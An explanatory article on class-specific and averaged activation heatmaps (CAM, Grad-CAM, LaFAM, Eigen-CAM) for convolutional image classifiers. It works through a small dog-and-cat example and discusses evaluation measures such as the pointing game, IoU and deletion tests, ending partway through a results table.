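# Averaged and class-specific heatmaps for explaining convolutional image classifiers

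## How feature maps become a heatmap

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a class for it, such as "dog" or "cat". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which detect patterns in the picture layer by layer and combine the detections into one number for each class. That number doesn't show which part of the picture produced it. The usual remedy is a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks some parts of the picture as more important than others. Many heatmaps for convolutional networks are made by adding together grids of numbers that the network computes while classifying the picture. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known version, class activation mapping (CAM). *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 papers that propose,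 refine or test maps of this kind, excluding those that only apply one.

Some methods explain a class the user chooses, so they draw one heatmap for "dog" and a different one for "cat". Others average all the feature maps and draw a single heatmap for the picture. The two kinds of heatmap can look similar, but they mean different things.

### From picture to class score

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. In a greyscale picture, each pixel has one number, from 0 for black to 255 for white (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A colour picture has three such grids, one each for red, green and blue.

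A convolutional layer applies a set of filters to these grids. A filter is a small block of weights, perhaps 3×3 for each colour, that the network learns during training. The layer places the filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds the products and writes the sum into a new grid. It then moves the filter along and repeats this until it has covered the whole picture. A filter with positive weights down its left side and negative weights down its right gives a large sum wherever bright turns to dark from left to right, so it detects one kind of vertical edge. Most networks then apply the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces every negative sum with 0.

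The finished grid is called a feature map, or channel. Each filter produces one feature map, so a layer with 1,024 filters produces a stack of 1,024 maps, which the next layer takes as its input. The patterns grow more complex with depth. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) notes from earlier experiments that neurons in the lower layers detect edges and colours, while those in the higher layers can detect objects and body parts. A high value in one cell of a late feature map therefore means, roughly, that the filter detected its pattern in that part of the picture.

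The grids also shrink on the way through the network, because layers skip positions or merge neighbouring cells. A picture of 224×224 pixels may end as a 14×14 or even 7×7 grid. The heatmap is made from the feature maps of a target layer, usually the last convolutional one. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, expected that layer to offer the best compromise between patterns high-level enough to concern whole objects and a spatial layout, which the fully connected layers after it lose.

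What remains is to get from a stack of maps to one number per class. In the networks that Zhou and colleagues built, global average pooling does the first part of this: it replaces each feature map with its mean. A stack of 1,024 maps becomes a list of 1,024 numbers, with no trace of where in the picture anything was. A final linear layer multiplies each mean by a weight and adds up the results, using a separate set of weights for every class. The sum is the class score, also known as the logit:

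score of class c = Σₖ (weight of map k for class c × mean of map k)

(Zhou and colleagues write the pooling step as a sum over cells, though they call it an average. With the same weights this multiplies every score by the number of cells and leaves the shape of the heatmap alone. They also set the constant term to zero, since it hardly affected classification.)

The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

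probability of class c = exp(score of c) / Σⱼ exp(score of j)

where j runs over all the classes. The probabilities add up to 1, so the classes compete. If the score for "cat" rises, the probability of "dog" falls, even though the score for "dog" has not moved.

### Adding the maps together

Pooling throws the positions away, but the feature maps from before the pooling step still have them. A heatmap method goes back to those maps and adds them up cell by cell:

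heatmap for class c = ReLU( Σₖ αₖᶜ × Aₖ )

Aₖ is the k-th feature map of the target layer, and αₖᶜ is its channel weight, the number by which the method multiplies that map before adding the maps together. The ReLU is the same function used inside the network, but here it sets negative values in the weighted sum to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included it to keep only the features that raise the class score, and found that localisation got worse without it. The original formula of Zhou and colleagues has no ReLU.

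Two steps then prepare the map for display. The software first normalises the values to run from 0 to 1, usually by subtracting the smallest value and dividing by the difference between the largest and the smallest. It then enlarges the small grid to the size of the picture, often by bilinear interpolation, which fills each new pixel with a weighted average of the nearest cells. This enlargement produces the smooth blobs in published heatmaps but adds no detail. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that its maps highlighted the right region in pictures of hands but could not separate the fingers, because each cell of the 14×14 grid stood for a patch of 16×16 pixels. The value in a cell can also depend on pixels well outside its own patch, because each filter in a late layer draws on a wide area of the picture.

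The methods differ mainly in the channel weights. An averaged activation map gives every feature map the same weight, so it is class-agnostic and looks the same whatever class the user asks about. A class activation map uses weights that depend on a target class. CAM takes its weights from the final linear layer, and Grad-CAM computes them from gradients. Other methods switch channels off or mask the image, then measure how the score changes. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) describes the choice of weights as the main problem that recent methods address, and also allows for weights that vary from cell to cell within one map. Eshghi and colleagues found that methods also differ in the choice of layer and in how researchers test the result.

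### A dog and a cat on four cells

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose that a network's last convolutional layer has only three filters, which detect dog faces, cat faces and fur, and that each produces a 2×2 map. The input picture has a dog at the top left and a cat at the bottom right. The "dog face" map has an 8 at top left, the "cat face" map has a 4 at bottom right, and the "fur" map has a 4 in both of those cells. Every other cell is 0.

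The weights for the class "dog" are 1 for dog face, −0.5 for cat face and 0.5 for fur. The weights for "cat" are −0.5, 1 and 0.5 in the same order. Fur counts in favour of both animals, and each face counts against the other animal. The heatmap for "dog" has a value of 1×8 − 0.5×0 + 0.5×4 = 10 at top left and 1×0 − 0.5×4 + 0.5×4 = 0 at bottom right.

| Map | Top left | Bottom right | Mean over all four cells |
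|---|---|---|---|
| Dog face | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Cat face | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Fur | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Average of the three maps | 4 | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| Dog map (dog weights) | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Cat map (cat weights), before ReLU | −2 | 6 | 1 |

With mean pooling, the class scores are 2.5 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", each equal to the mean of its class map. If these are the only two classes, the softmax turns the scores into probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18.

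The averaged map is strongest on the dog and two-thirds as strong on the cat, and it doesn't change when the user asks about the cat. The class-specific maps for dog and cat each single out the corresponding animal.

Cells in a heatmap can be 0 for different reasons. In the dog map, the top-right cell is 0 because no filter responded there, while the bottom-right cell is 0 because the fur adds 2 and the cat's face subtracts 2. Both cells get the same colour. In the cat map, the ReLU turns −2 into 0, so the viewer can't see that the dog's face lowered the score for "cat". Normalisation also scales the dog map's peak of 10 and the cat map's peak of 6 to 1, so two equally red spots can belong to classes with quite different scores.

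### Three properties of a heatmap

What should a good heatmap do? Researchers have at least three things in mind, and a heatmap can have one without the others.

- **Faithfulness** is the degree to which a heatmap marks what the model used to reach its score.
- **Localisation** is the degree to which it covers the object that a human annotator marked.
- **Class discrimination** means that the method gives different heatmaps for different classes, each marking the evidence for its own class.

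In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) separate faithfulness from localisation with a picture of a car on a road. If the classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a heatmap that marks the road is faithful, but it scores lower when compared with a box around the car. Conversely, a separate object detector could outline the dog for "dog" and the cat for "cat", localising and discriminating perfectly with no connection to the classifier. And if a picture contains one dog on a plain lawn, an averaged map may cover the dog well, even though it would be the same map for "cat".

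Another of their pictures shows several sheep, and ResNet-50, a standard network, gave some probability to "cow". The importance map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, possibly because the training data had few black sheep. Localisation accuracy can't be measured here because there is no cow to draw a box around, but the map is still a useful clue to the network's mistake.

Selvaraju and colleagues call a visual explanation class-discriminative if it localises the target category in the image, so their definition ties class discrimination to localisation. Their main illustration is a photograph of a cat and a dog, for which some older gradient methods produced nearly identical pictures for either animal. They still tested localisation and faithfulness in separate experiments. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) also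 tests them separately, on the grounds that no single metric fully captures the quality of an explanation.

### Measures that need a human annotator

The *pointing game*, which Zhang and colleagues devised, looks only at the highest point of the heatmap. If that point lies on an annotated object of the target class, it is a hit, and otherwise a miss. For each class

accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

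and the final figure is the mean over classes. Zhang and colleagues allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object, to be fair to maps as coarse as 7 cells across. The game asks nothing about the extent of the object, and it takes no account of whether the network classified the picture correctly.

A pointing score should be compared with a baseline. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, always pointing at the center of the image scored 69.5%, because photographers tend to put things in the middle. The same method scored 42.6% on the harder subset, where the objects are small and at least one other class is present. When images contain several classes, the pointing game also partly tests whether a heatmap can distinguish between them. In the four-cell example, the averaged map peaks on the dog, so it scores a hit for "dog" and a miss for "cat", while each class map scores a hit for its own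 animal.

*Intersection over union* (IoU) does take extent into account. The researcher chooses a threshold, keeps the part of the heatmap above it and compares that part with the annotated region:

IoU = area inside both / area inside at least one

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) compare the pixels left after thresholding directly with the annotator's box. Others first turn the heatmap into a box. Zhou and colleagues keep everything above 20% of the maximum and draw a box around the largest connected piece, and Selvaraju and colleagues do the same at 15%. A common rule then accepts the box if its IoU with the annotator's box is at least 0.5, and the localisation error is the share of pictures that fail this test. In the ImageNet localisation contest, the predicted class must also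 be correct.

The threshold strongly affects the averaged map's IoU. Suppose the dog's annotated box is the top-left cell and the cat's is the bottom-right cell. After normalisation, the averaged map is 1 on the dog and 0.67 on the cat. At a threshold of 0.5, both cells are kept and the IoU is 0.5 for either animal. At 0.7, only the dog's cell is kept, so the IoU is 1 for the dog and 0 for the cat. The two class maps each have an IoU of 1 for their own animal at both thresholds.

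IoU also rewards a map for covering the whole object, including parts the classifier may never have needed. *FAME* (2026) raises this objection even though it uses the measure. The pointing game has a related limit because it checks a map against what an annotator considered important, as *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) points out. It cannot by itself reveal that a classifier relies on an effective but unexpected cue. To find that out, the researcher has to change the image and run the network again.

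### Measures that change the picture

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced *deletion* and *insertion* in the form that most later papers use. For deletion, the researcher removes pixels from the picture in order from the highest heatmap value to the lowest and records the probability of the target class as they are removed. The score is the area under the curve of that probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A low area is good because it means the heatmap gave the highest values to the pixels that mattered. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the picture and restores the original pixels in the same order. The score is again the area under the curve, but a high area is good.

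The two tests hide pixels differently. In deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues set the removed pixels to a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. In insertion, they blur the hidden pixels, which avoids most of the sharp edges that a constant background would create. With those edges, an oval piece of the picture might look like a balloon to the network.

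*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets a deletion area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the network stops recognizing the albatross entirely. This interpretation is exact only for a deletion curve that stays at 1 and then drops straight to 0, but it gives the right idea.

The dog and cat example can show the first step of a deletion test. If blanking out the top-left quarter of the picture sets the top-left cell to 0 in all three feature maps and changes nothing else, the probability of "dog" falls from 0.82 to 0.18. Under the same assumption, blanking out the bottom-right quarter instead raises it to 0.95. The score for "dog" is still 2.5, as the 0 in the dog map would suggest, but the score for "cat" drops from 1 to −0.5, and the softmax calculates the probability of "dog" from both scores.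 Deletion tests usually measure this probability, although heatmaps usually explain the score.

*Average drop* and *average increase* come from Chattopadhyay and colleagues, who called the latter "% increase in confidence". Both need one altered picture instead of a long series. The researcher multiplies the original picture, pixel by pixel, by the enlarged heatmap, so that unimportant regions go dark, and shows the result to the network. Let Yᵢ be the network's confidence in the target class for the full picture i, Oᵢ its confidence for the darkened version, and N the number of pictures. Then

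average drop = (100 / N) × Σᵢ max(0, Yᵢ − Oᵢ) / Yᵢ

average increase = (100 / N) × number of pictures with Oᵢ > Yᵢ

If the confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the picture's drop is 50%. The confidence can also rise, for instance when the surroundings were a distraction. The drop then counts as 0, and the picture adds to the average increase. In the example, the normalised dog map leaves only the top-left quarter visible and raises the confidence in "dog" from 0.82 to 0.95, so this picture has a drop of 0 and counts as an increase. A lower average drop and a higher average increase are better.

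These four measures are still commonly used. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which classifies crop diseases from photographs of leaves, reports all four over 200 test images. Deletion and insertion depend only on how the heatmap ranks the pixels, whereas average drop and average increase depend on the heatmap's values. Squaring every value of a normalised map therefore leaves the deletion and insertion areas unchanged, but it would darken every pixel whose heatmap value is between 0 and 1, which could change the average drop and average increase.

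## Heatmaps that use no class

Researchers added up feature maps without regard to class for years before anyone proposed the result as an explanation of a classifier. They wanted to find objects in pictures or train smaller networks, and a map that ignores the class can work well for both.

### Adding up activations to find objects

In *Selective Convolutional Descriptor Aggregation for Fine-Grained Image Retrieval*, Wei, Luo and colleagues (2016) searched unlabelled collections of photographs for the same bird species or car model as in a query photograph. Background would confuse the search, so they first located the main object in each picture. They used VGG-16, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, without retraining it on the birds or cars. For a picture of 224×224 pixels, its last pooling layer gives 512 feature maps of 7×7 cells.

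A single feature map was of little use for locating an object, because the part of the image it responded to was inconsistent. One of the 512 maps responded to a pine warbler's tail in one photograph and to a black-capped vireo's head in another. A different map responded to a German shepherd's head, but only to background in a picture of a cockapoo. Wei and colleagues reasoned that if many maps respond in the same place, that place probably belongs to an object. They added up all 512 maps, kept the cells above the mean of the summed map, and discarded all but the largest connected piece.

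To test this, they drew the smallest box around the remaining piece and counted the box as correct if its IoU with the annotator's box was above 0.5. The table gives the percentage of correct boxes with and without the last step, along with the result of an older unsupervised method that matches regions across pictures.

| Photographs | Largest piece only | All cells above the mean | Older method |
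|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.79 | 45.18 | 69.37 |
| Dogs | 78.86 | 68.67 | 36.23 |
| Aircraft | 94.91 | 59.83 | 42.11 |
| Cars | 90.96 | 79.36 | 93.05 |

The sum finds objects well, but it needs cleaning up because plants, clouds and grass also activate some channels. A few stray cells can stretch the box far beyond the object. This error is greatest for birds and aircraft, which mostly fill less than half of the picture.

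In the four-cell example, the summed map is 12 on the dog, 8 on the cat and 0 elsewhere. Its mean is 5, so both animals pass the threshold. If their regions don't touch, the last step keeps only the larger region, even if the user is looking for the other animal. This hardly matters in a collection where each photograph shows one bird.

### Attention maps for training a smaller network

Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, called maps of this kind activation-based attention maps. They tried three ways of combining the channels in each cell:

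sum = Σₖ |Aₖ|

sum of powers = Σₖ |Aₖ|ᵖ, with p > 1

maximum = maxₖ |Aₖ|ᵖ

Activations after a ReLU are never negative. Their plain sum is the averaged map multiplied by the number of channels, so the two maps are identical after normalisation. Raising the activations to a power p before summing gives more weight to the strongest ones. In the example, p = 2 gives 8² + 4² = 80 on the dog and 4² + 4² = 32 on the cat. The cat is then 40% as bright as the dog, compared with 67% in the averaged map. With p = 4 it is only 12% as bright. The calculation uses no class, although a viewer might mistake such a map for an explanation of "dog".

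The heatmap depends on the layer as well. In a face recognition network, the middle layers were most active around the eyes, nose and lips, while the top layers responded to the whole face. Zagoruyko and Komodakis also compared networks of different accuracy and found that the more accurate networks' maps matched the predicted objects more closely.

They used the maps to train a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". Training penalised the student for wrong predictions and for differences between its attention maps and the teacher's. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, matching the teacher's maps cut one student's error from 8.77% to 7.93%, compared with 6.31% for the teacher. Copying the full stack of activations instead cut it only to 8.51%. On ImageNet, the error of a ResNet-18 student fell from 30.4% to 29.3%.

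The maps therefore contain useful information about how a network processes a picture, but they don't show whether a bright cell raised a particular class score. Zagoruyko and Komodakis explicitly assume that the size of a neuron's activation indicates how important that neuron is for the picture. However, a very active channel can have a weight of 0 for the target class, so it brightens the map without affecting the score. It can also have a negative weight, like the cat-face channel for "dog", and brighten the map while lowering the score.

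### LaFAM as an explanation method

Karjauv and Albayrak (2024), in *LaFAM*, proposed the averaged map as an explanation method in its own right. The name stands for label-free activation map. For a layer with K channels, the average in each cell is

Ā = (1/K) × Σₖ Aₖ

and the heatmap is

LaFAM = Up(N(Ā))

where N is the normalisation and Up the enlargement to the size of the picture. The software runs the network once, and there is nothing to tune except the choice of layer.

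Karjauv and Albayrak write that the literature has largely overlooked raw activations, although their method uses the same arithmetic as the summed maps of 2016. The new part is a comparison with other explanation methods. They also say that the non-negative values left by the ReLU represent a positive contribution to the output. That doesn't follow, because the next layer may multiply a positive activation by a negative weight.

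The comparison with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, whose last convolutional layer has 2,048 channels of 7×7 cells. The images came from the validation sets of ImageNet-S and PASCAL VOC 2012, in which annotators have marked the exact outline of each object. Filtering left 11,294 ImageNet-S images and 753 VOC images.

| Measure (higher is better) | ImageNet-S: Grad-CAM | ImageNet-S: LaFAM | VOC: Grad-CAM | VOC: LaFAM |
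|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 94.00 | 90.67 | 90.83 | 91.23 |
| Sparseness | 42.74 | 34.82 | 44.39 | 36.20 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 50.28 | 45.89 | 40.44 | 37.13 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 62.22 | 59.50 | 53.53 | 53.94 |
| Top-K intersection | 75.07 | 69.09 | 65.46 | 63.42 |
| AUC | 83.12 | 80.45 | 82.87 | 84.00 |

Sparseness is high when a few cells hold most of the heatmap's total value. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of that total inside the object's outline. The next two measures show whether the highest-ranked pixels lie on the object. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well the heatmap separates object pixels from the rest across all thresholds.

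Grad-CAM does better than LaFAM on all six measures for ImageNet-S, while on VOC each method leads on three. If every picture counts equally, LaFAM's lead in the pointing game on VOC is about three pictures out of 753, and Grad-CAM's lead on ImageNet-S is about 376 out of 11,294. Still, LaFAM's plain average comes surprisingly close to a method that uses the class.

The choice of pictures helps explain why. Karjauv and Albayrak discarded every picture whose mask contained several classes and narrowed the VOC pictures down to 13 labels. This removes the cases in which the class matters. If the cat is removed from the example, the only activations left are 8 for dog face and 4 for fur, both at top left. The averaged map is then 4 in that cell and 0 elsewhere, and the dog map is 10 there and 0 elsewhere. After normalisation the two heatmaps are identical, so any localisation measure would give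 them the same score, even though the averaged map would also be the heatmap for "cat".

In *Rethinking Gradient Weight's Influence over Saliency Map Estimation*, Fahim, Saqib and colleagues (2022) found that a plain sum of the feature maps can mark the object in a picture with a single class but is not suitable for pictures with two, such as a cat beside a dog. Their evidence for this is a set of example pictures rather than a count, but the four-cell example leads to the same conclusion.

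The comparison also puts Grad-CAM at a disadvantage. Karjauv and Albayrak applied it to the class that ResNet-50 predicted, which was not always the class of the annotated object. On VOC, the network could predict only ImageNet labels, which differ from VOC's. When the prediction was wrong, Grad-CAM could score lower because it marked the evidence for that prediction.

### When the network is wrong

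Karjauv and Albayrak consider it an advantage that LaFAM uses no class. They show several images that ResNet-50 misclassified, in which LaFAM highlighted the labeled object and Grad-CAM highlighted a different one. In their view, Grad-CAM's explanations can be wrong or misleading when the prediction is incorrect. They suggest that the network may have detected the labeled object, but that another object in the scene produced a higher score.

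To explain a misclassification, a heatmap has to show the evidence for the class the network predicted. If the network classifies a picture as "dog" because of a dog in the corner, a heatmap that marks the dog is correct, even if the picture is labelled "cat". A heatmap that marks the cat locates the labelled object but doesn't explain the prediction.

The averaged map doesn't always mark the labelled object either. Suppose the annotator labelled the four-cell picture "cat". The network misclassifies it as "dog", and the averaged map peaks on the dog, just as the dog map does. LaFAM finds the labelled object in a misclassified picture only if that object activates the channels more strongly than everything else. Karjauv and Albayrak don't report how often this happens.

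The evidence for a class may lie in the background. Fahim and colleagues examined photographs of an albatross for which "ruddy turnstone", a small shorebird, was the secondary class. They found that most of ImageNet's pictures of ruddy turnstones had a stony shore in the background, and suspected that the network had learned to associate the stones with the bird. They did not test this by covering the stones and measuring the change in the score. If they are right, a heatmap for "ruddy turnstone" should mark the stones, and a map that marks only the albatross would hide this association.

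An averaged map can still help with a misclassified picture. If it is bright on the labelled object, the last layer responded there, and the mistake may have arisen when the network weighted the responses. But the map doesn't show which channels responded, and they might have detected a cat's face or just fur. A user who knows the correct label can get a more specific answer by drawing class maps for both the predicted class and the correct one. Grad-CAM allows this because it can explain any class the network knows.

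### Networks that have no classes

The case for LaFAM is stronger when the network never learned any classes. In self-supervised learning, a network trains on unlabelled pictures, for example by learning to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph. It outputs a list of numbers, called an embedding, that other programs can use. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) points out that most explanation methods need a label to select which part of the output to explain. The individual numbers in an embedding often don't correspond to anything meaningful, so there is no obvious one to pick.

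Karjauv and Albayrak compared LaFAM with RELAX on ResNet-50 models trained with two self-supervised methods, SimCLR and SwAV. RELAX masks random parts of the image and compares the embedding of each masked image with that of the original. It then adds up the masks, giving more weight to those that left the embedding similar. RELAX used 2,048 masks of 7×7 cells, and each cell had a probability of 0.5 of being left visible.

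LaFAM scored higher than RELAX on all six measures, for both networks and both image datasets. In the pointing game on ImageNet-S, LaFAM scored 92.14 and RELAX 88.29 with SimCLR, and 89.90 and 85.47 with SwAV. On VOC, the scores were 94.68 and 91.63 with SimCLR, and 93.62 and 82.73 with SwAV. LaFAM also runs the network only once, while RELAX runs it thousands of times. Karjauv and Albayrak acknowledge that more masks with smaller cells would improve RELAX, but would also require more computation.

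All of these measures compare the heatmap with an object's outline, so they test localisation. Unlike LaFAM, RELAX changes the picture and measures how the output changes. If SwAV's embedding depends partly on the background, RELAX might score lower for marking it. Karjauv and Albayrak's maps suggest that much of the difference in scores comes from noise in RELAX, but their experiment can't separate the effect of noise from that of marking the background.

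A method can also explain a particular output without using classes. *Feature Activation Map* (2023) starts from the similarity score between two pictures, which retrieval systems use to rank results, and weights each channel by its contribution to that score. The same photograph of a dog and a cat can therefore have different heatmaps depending on the picture it is compared with, whereas LaFAM would produce the same heatmap each time.

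### Eigen-CAM

LaFAM gives all channels the same weight. Eigen-CAM (Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) gives them different weights, based on the dominant pattern in the stack of feature maps rather than on the class.

The method arranges the activations in a matrix O, with one row for each cell of the grid and one column for each channel. A singular value decomposition then splits the matrix into three factors:

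O = UΣVᵀ

The first column of V, written v₁, contains one weight per channel, and the heatmap is

Eigen-CAM = O × v₁

v₁ maximizes the sum of the squared heatmap values among all lists of weights whose squares add up to 1. Channels therefore get large weights when they are strongly active and are active in the same cells as other strong channels.

In the example, the dog's row is (8, 0, 4), the cat's row is (0, 4, 4) and the other two rows contain only zeros. The weights come out at about 0.83 for dog face, 0.13 for cat face and 0.54 for fur. This gives

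dog's cell = 0.83×8 + 0.54×4 ≈ 8.8

cat's cell = 0.13×4 + 0.54×4 ≈ 2.7

The cat is now only 30% as bright as the dog, so this heatmap looks more like the dog map than the averaged map does. But the dog is brighter only because its activations are larger, and the heatmap would be the same if the user asked about the cat. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) states more generally that Eigen-CAM does not reflect the contribution to the class prediction.

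Bany Muhammad and Yeasin call v₁ the first principal component. Strictly speaking, principal component analysis first centres the data, here by subtracting each feature map's mean from that map, but their formula omits this step. With centring, the example gives about 6.4 on the dog, −1.5 on the cat and −2.5 in the empty cells. When these values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the cat gets 0.11, compared with 0.30 without centring.

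Some software does centre the activations. The code in Datature's *Understanding Your YOLOv8 Model with Eigen CAM*, written for an object detector, includes a comment that the image comes out negative without centring. This is probably because the sign of v₁ is arbitrary, since multiplying all the weights by −1 gives a vector that fits the definition equally well. Centring does not determine the sign, so a program still needs a rule for choosing it. Two programs described as Eigen-CAM can therefore produce different heatmaps for the same picture.

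Bany Muhammad and Yeasin measured localisation error on the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. Eigen-CAM had the lowest error on four of the five networks. On VGG-16, its error was 47.67%, compared with 55.22% for the next-best method and 56.51% for Grad-CAM. The exception was ResNet-101, where the original CAM had an error of 48.34% and Eigen-CAM 55.26%. The comparison is uneven because the other methods' boxes counted only for pictures that the network had classified correctly, while Eigen-CAM's counted for all pictures. If a wrong class is an automatic error for the other methods, as it is in the ImageNet contest, part of Eigen-CAM's lead comes from the scoring rule.

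Like LaFAM, Eigen-CAM is supposed to work best when the classifier fails. For one picture, VGG-16 gave "dogsled" a probability of 0.543 and "collie" 0.133, and Bany Muhammad and Yeasin report that Eigen-CAM successfully marked the features of a collie. However, the heatmap marks a dog, which is also quite good evidence for a dogsled, so it doesn't favour either label.

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin also tested adversarial pictures, which contain changes too small for a person to notice but large enough to make the network change its answer. Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed along with the answer, while Eigen-CAM's stayed almost identical. They regard this as robustness, which is correct for locating the object, but it is a weakness in an explanation because a heatmap that stays the same can't show why the answer changed. They infer that the disturbance mainly affects the layers after the convolutional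 ones. That is possible, but Eigen-CAM shows only the strongest pattern in the feature maps, so smaller changes in other channels could alter the class scores and barely show up in the heatmap.

### Why averages and class maps look alike

A little algebra explains when a class map will resemble the averaged map. For a given class c, let ᾱᶜ be the mean of its channel weights and let δₖᶜ be the amount by which the weight of channel k differs from that mean:

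αₖᶜ = ᾱᶜ + δₖᶜ

Putting this into the weighted sum gives, before any ReLU,

class map = Σₖ αₖᶜ × Aₖ = (K × ᾱᶜ) × averaged map + Σₖ δₖᶜ × Aₖ

Every class map is therefore the averaged map multiplied by K × ᾱᶜ, plus a class-specific part. The factor K × ᾱᶜ is the sum of the class's channel weights. In the example, the weights for "dog" are 1, −0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1. The weights for "cat" also add up to 1, so both class maps contain the averaged map with a factor of 1.

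| | Top left (dog) | Bottom right (cat) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged map, shared by both classes | 4 | 2.67 |
| Part specific to "dog" | 6 | −2.67 |
| Dog map | 10 | 0 |
| Part specific to "cat" | −6 | 3.33 |
| Cat map, before ReLU | −2 | 6 |

The deviations δₖᶜ add up to 0 across the channels, so the class-specific part is 0 in any cell where all channels are equally active, however strong the activations are. It is positive where the channels that favour the class are more active than the others, and negative where they are less active.

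A class map looks like the averaged map when its class-specific part is small or has much the same shape as the averaged map. The first can happen when the weights differ little from their mean, and the second when the picture contains a single object that activates nearly all the channels in the same cells. In the second case, the weights change only the brightness of those cells, and normalisation removes that difference if the weighted sum is positive. LaFAM's test pictures, which have one annotated class each, come close to this case.

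The shared part can also make the maps for two classes look alike. Fahim and colleagues noticed traces of the unwanted animal even in weighted heatmaps, and *CASE* (2025) found that Grad-CAM's maps for a network's two most probable classes often did not differ. In the example, the dog map shows no cat only because −2.67 happens to cancel 2.67 exactly.

The network's predictions do not determine the size of the shared part. Adding 1 to every channel weight for both classes raises the two scores by 5 each, from 2.5 and 1 to 7.5 and 6. The softmax still gives 0.82 and 0.18, and the probabilities for any other picture are also unchanged. But both class maps now contain the averaged map four times instead of once. The dog map becomes 22 on the dog and 8 on the cat, and the cat map becomes 10 on the dog and 14 on the cat, so each heatmap now marks both animals.

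## CAM and Grad-CAM

The dog and cat example used assumed channel weights. In a real network, CAM and Grad-CAM obtain these weights in different ways. Where both methods apply, their heatmaps agree except in cells with negative values, which Grad-CAM sets to 0.

### Splitting a class score among the cells

Take a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. Let Aₖ(i, j) be the value of feature map k in cell (i, j), Z the number of cells, and wₖᶜ the weight of map k for class c. The linear layer may also add a bias bᶜ, a constant that doesn't depend on the picture. The class score is then

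score of class c = Σₖ wₖᶜ × [ (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) ] + bᶜ

The network averages each map over the cells and then adds up the weighted averages. Doing this in the opposite order gives the same result:

score of class c = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ [ Σₖ wₖᶜ × Aₖ(i, j) ] + bᶜ

The expression in brackets is a weighted sum of the feature maps' values at a single cell. Zhou and colleagues call the grid of these sums the class activation map. The class score is therefore the mean of this map plus the bias.

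In the example, the top-left cell accounts for the whole score for "dog", since 10/4 = 2.5. For "cat", the same cell contributes −2/4 = −0.5 and the bottom-right cell contributes 6/4 = 1.5. These contributions add up to the score of 1.

This split is exact, but it stops at the last convolutional layer, so it doesn't show which pixels produced the activations. It also leaves out the bias, which has no position in the picture. If "dog" had a bias of 3, its score would rise to 5.5 and its heatmap would stay the same.

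The filters in the example resemble real ones. When Zhou and colleagues ranked a network's filters by their weights for "Lakeland terrier", the top filters included detectors of dog faces and body fur. They also drew maps of one building for several classes. The map for "dome" marked the round upper part, while the map for "palace" marked the flat lower part.

### Why the network must end this way

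Swapping the sums works because the network only adds the activations and multiplies them by fixed numbers on the way to the score. A second linear layer with a ReLU before it would break this. Suppose a unit in between computes

ReLU(mean of dog face − mean of cat face)

For the example picture, this is ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. With only the dog it would be 2, and with only the cat it would be 0. These two values don't add up to 1, so the unit's output can't be divided into a fixed amount for each cell.

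CAM also requires global average pooling, which VGG-16 lacks. The first fully connected layer of VGG-16 has a separate weight for every cell of every map, so CAM has no single number to use as the channel weight.

Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each map, would make the score depend on one cell per map. Zhou and colleagues expected this to train a network to detect one distinctive part of an object, whereas average pooling would train it to detect all such parts. They trained GoogLeNet both ways. The classification errors were similar, at 35.0% with average pooling and 35.6% with max pooling. The localisation error was slightly lower with average pooling, as they expected, at 56.40% compared with 57.78%.

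CAM users must therefore choose or build a suitable network. In *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping*, Gu, Weng and colleagues (2020) trained a small traffic-sign classifier with this ending because CAM requires it. Zhou and colleagues instead adapted existing networks by removing the fully connected layers, adding a convolutional layer with 1,024 filters, and retraining on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs.

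The change made the networks somewhat worse at classification. VGG's error rose from 31.2% to 33.4%, GoogLeNet's from 31.9% to 35.0%, and AlexNet's from 42.6% to 51.1%. Adding two convolutional layers to AlexNet reduced its error to 44.9%. Another drawback is that the heatmap explains the modified network, not the original one.

### The first ImageNet results

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a network trained only on class labels could locate objects. For each of the network's five most probable classes, they drew a box from the class map using the 20% threshold. The top-5 error is the share of pictures for which none of the five guesses has both the right class and a good enough box. The top-1 error is calculated the same way, but using only the most probable class.

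The table lists percentage errors on the ImageNet validation images. The pixel-gradient method, from earlier work, marks the pixels where a small change most affects the class score.

| Method and network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| CAM, modified GoogLeNet | 56.40 | 43.00 |
| CAM, modified VGG | 57.20 | 45.14 |
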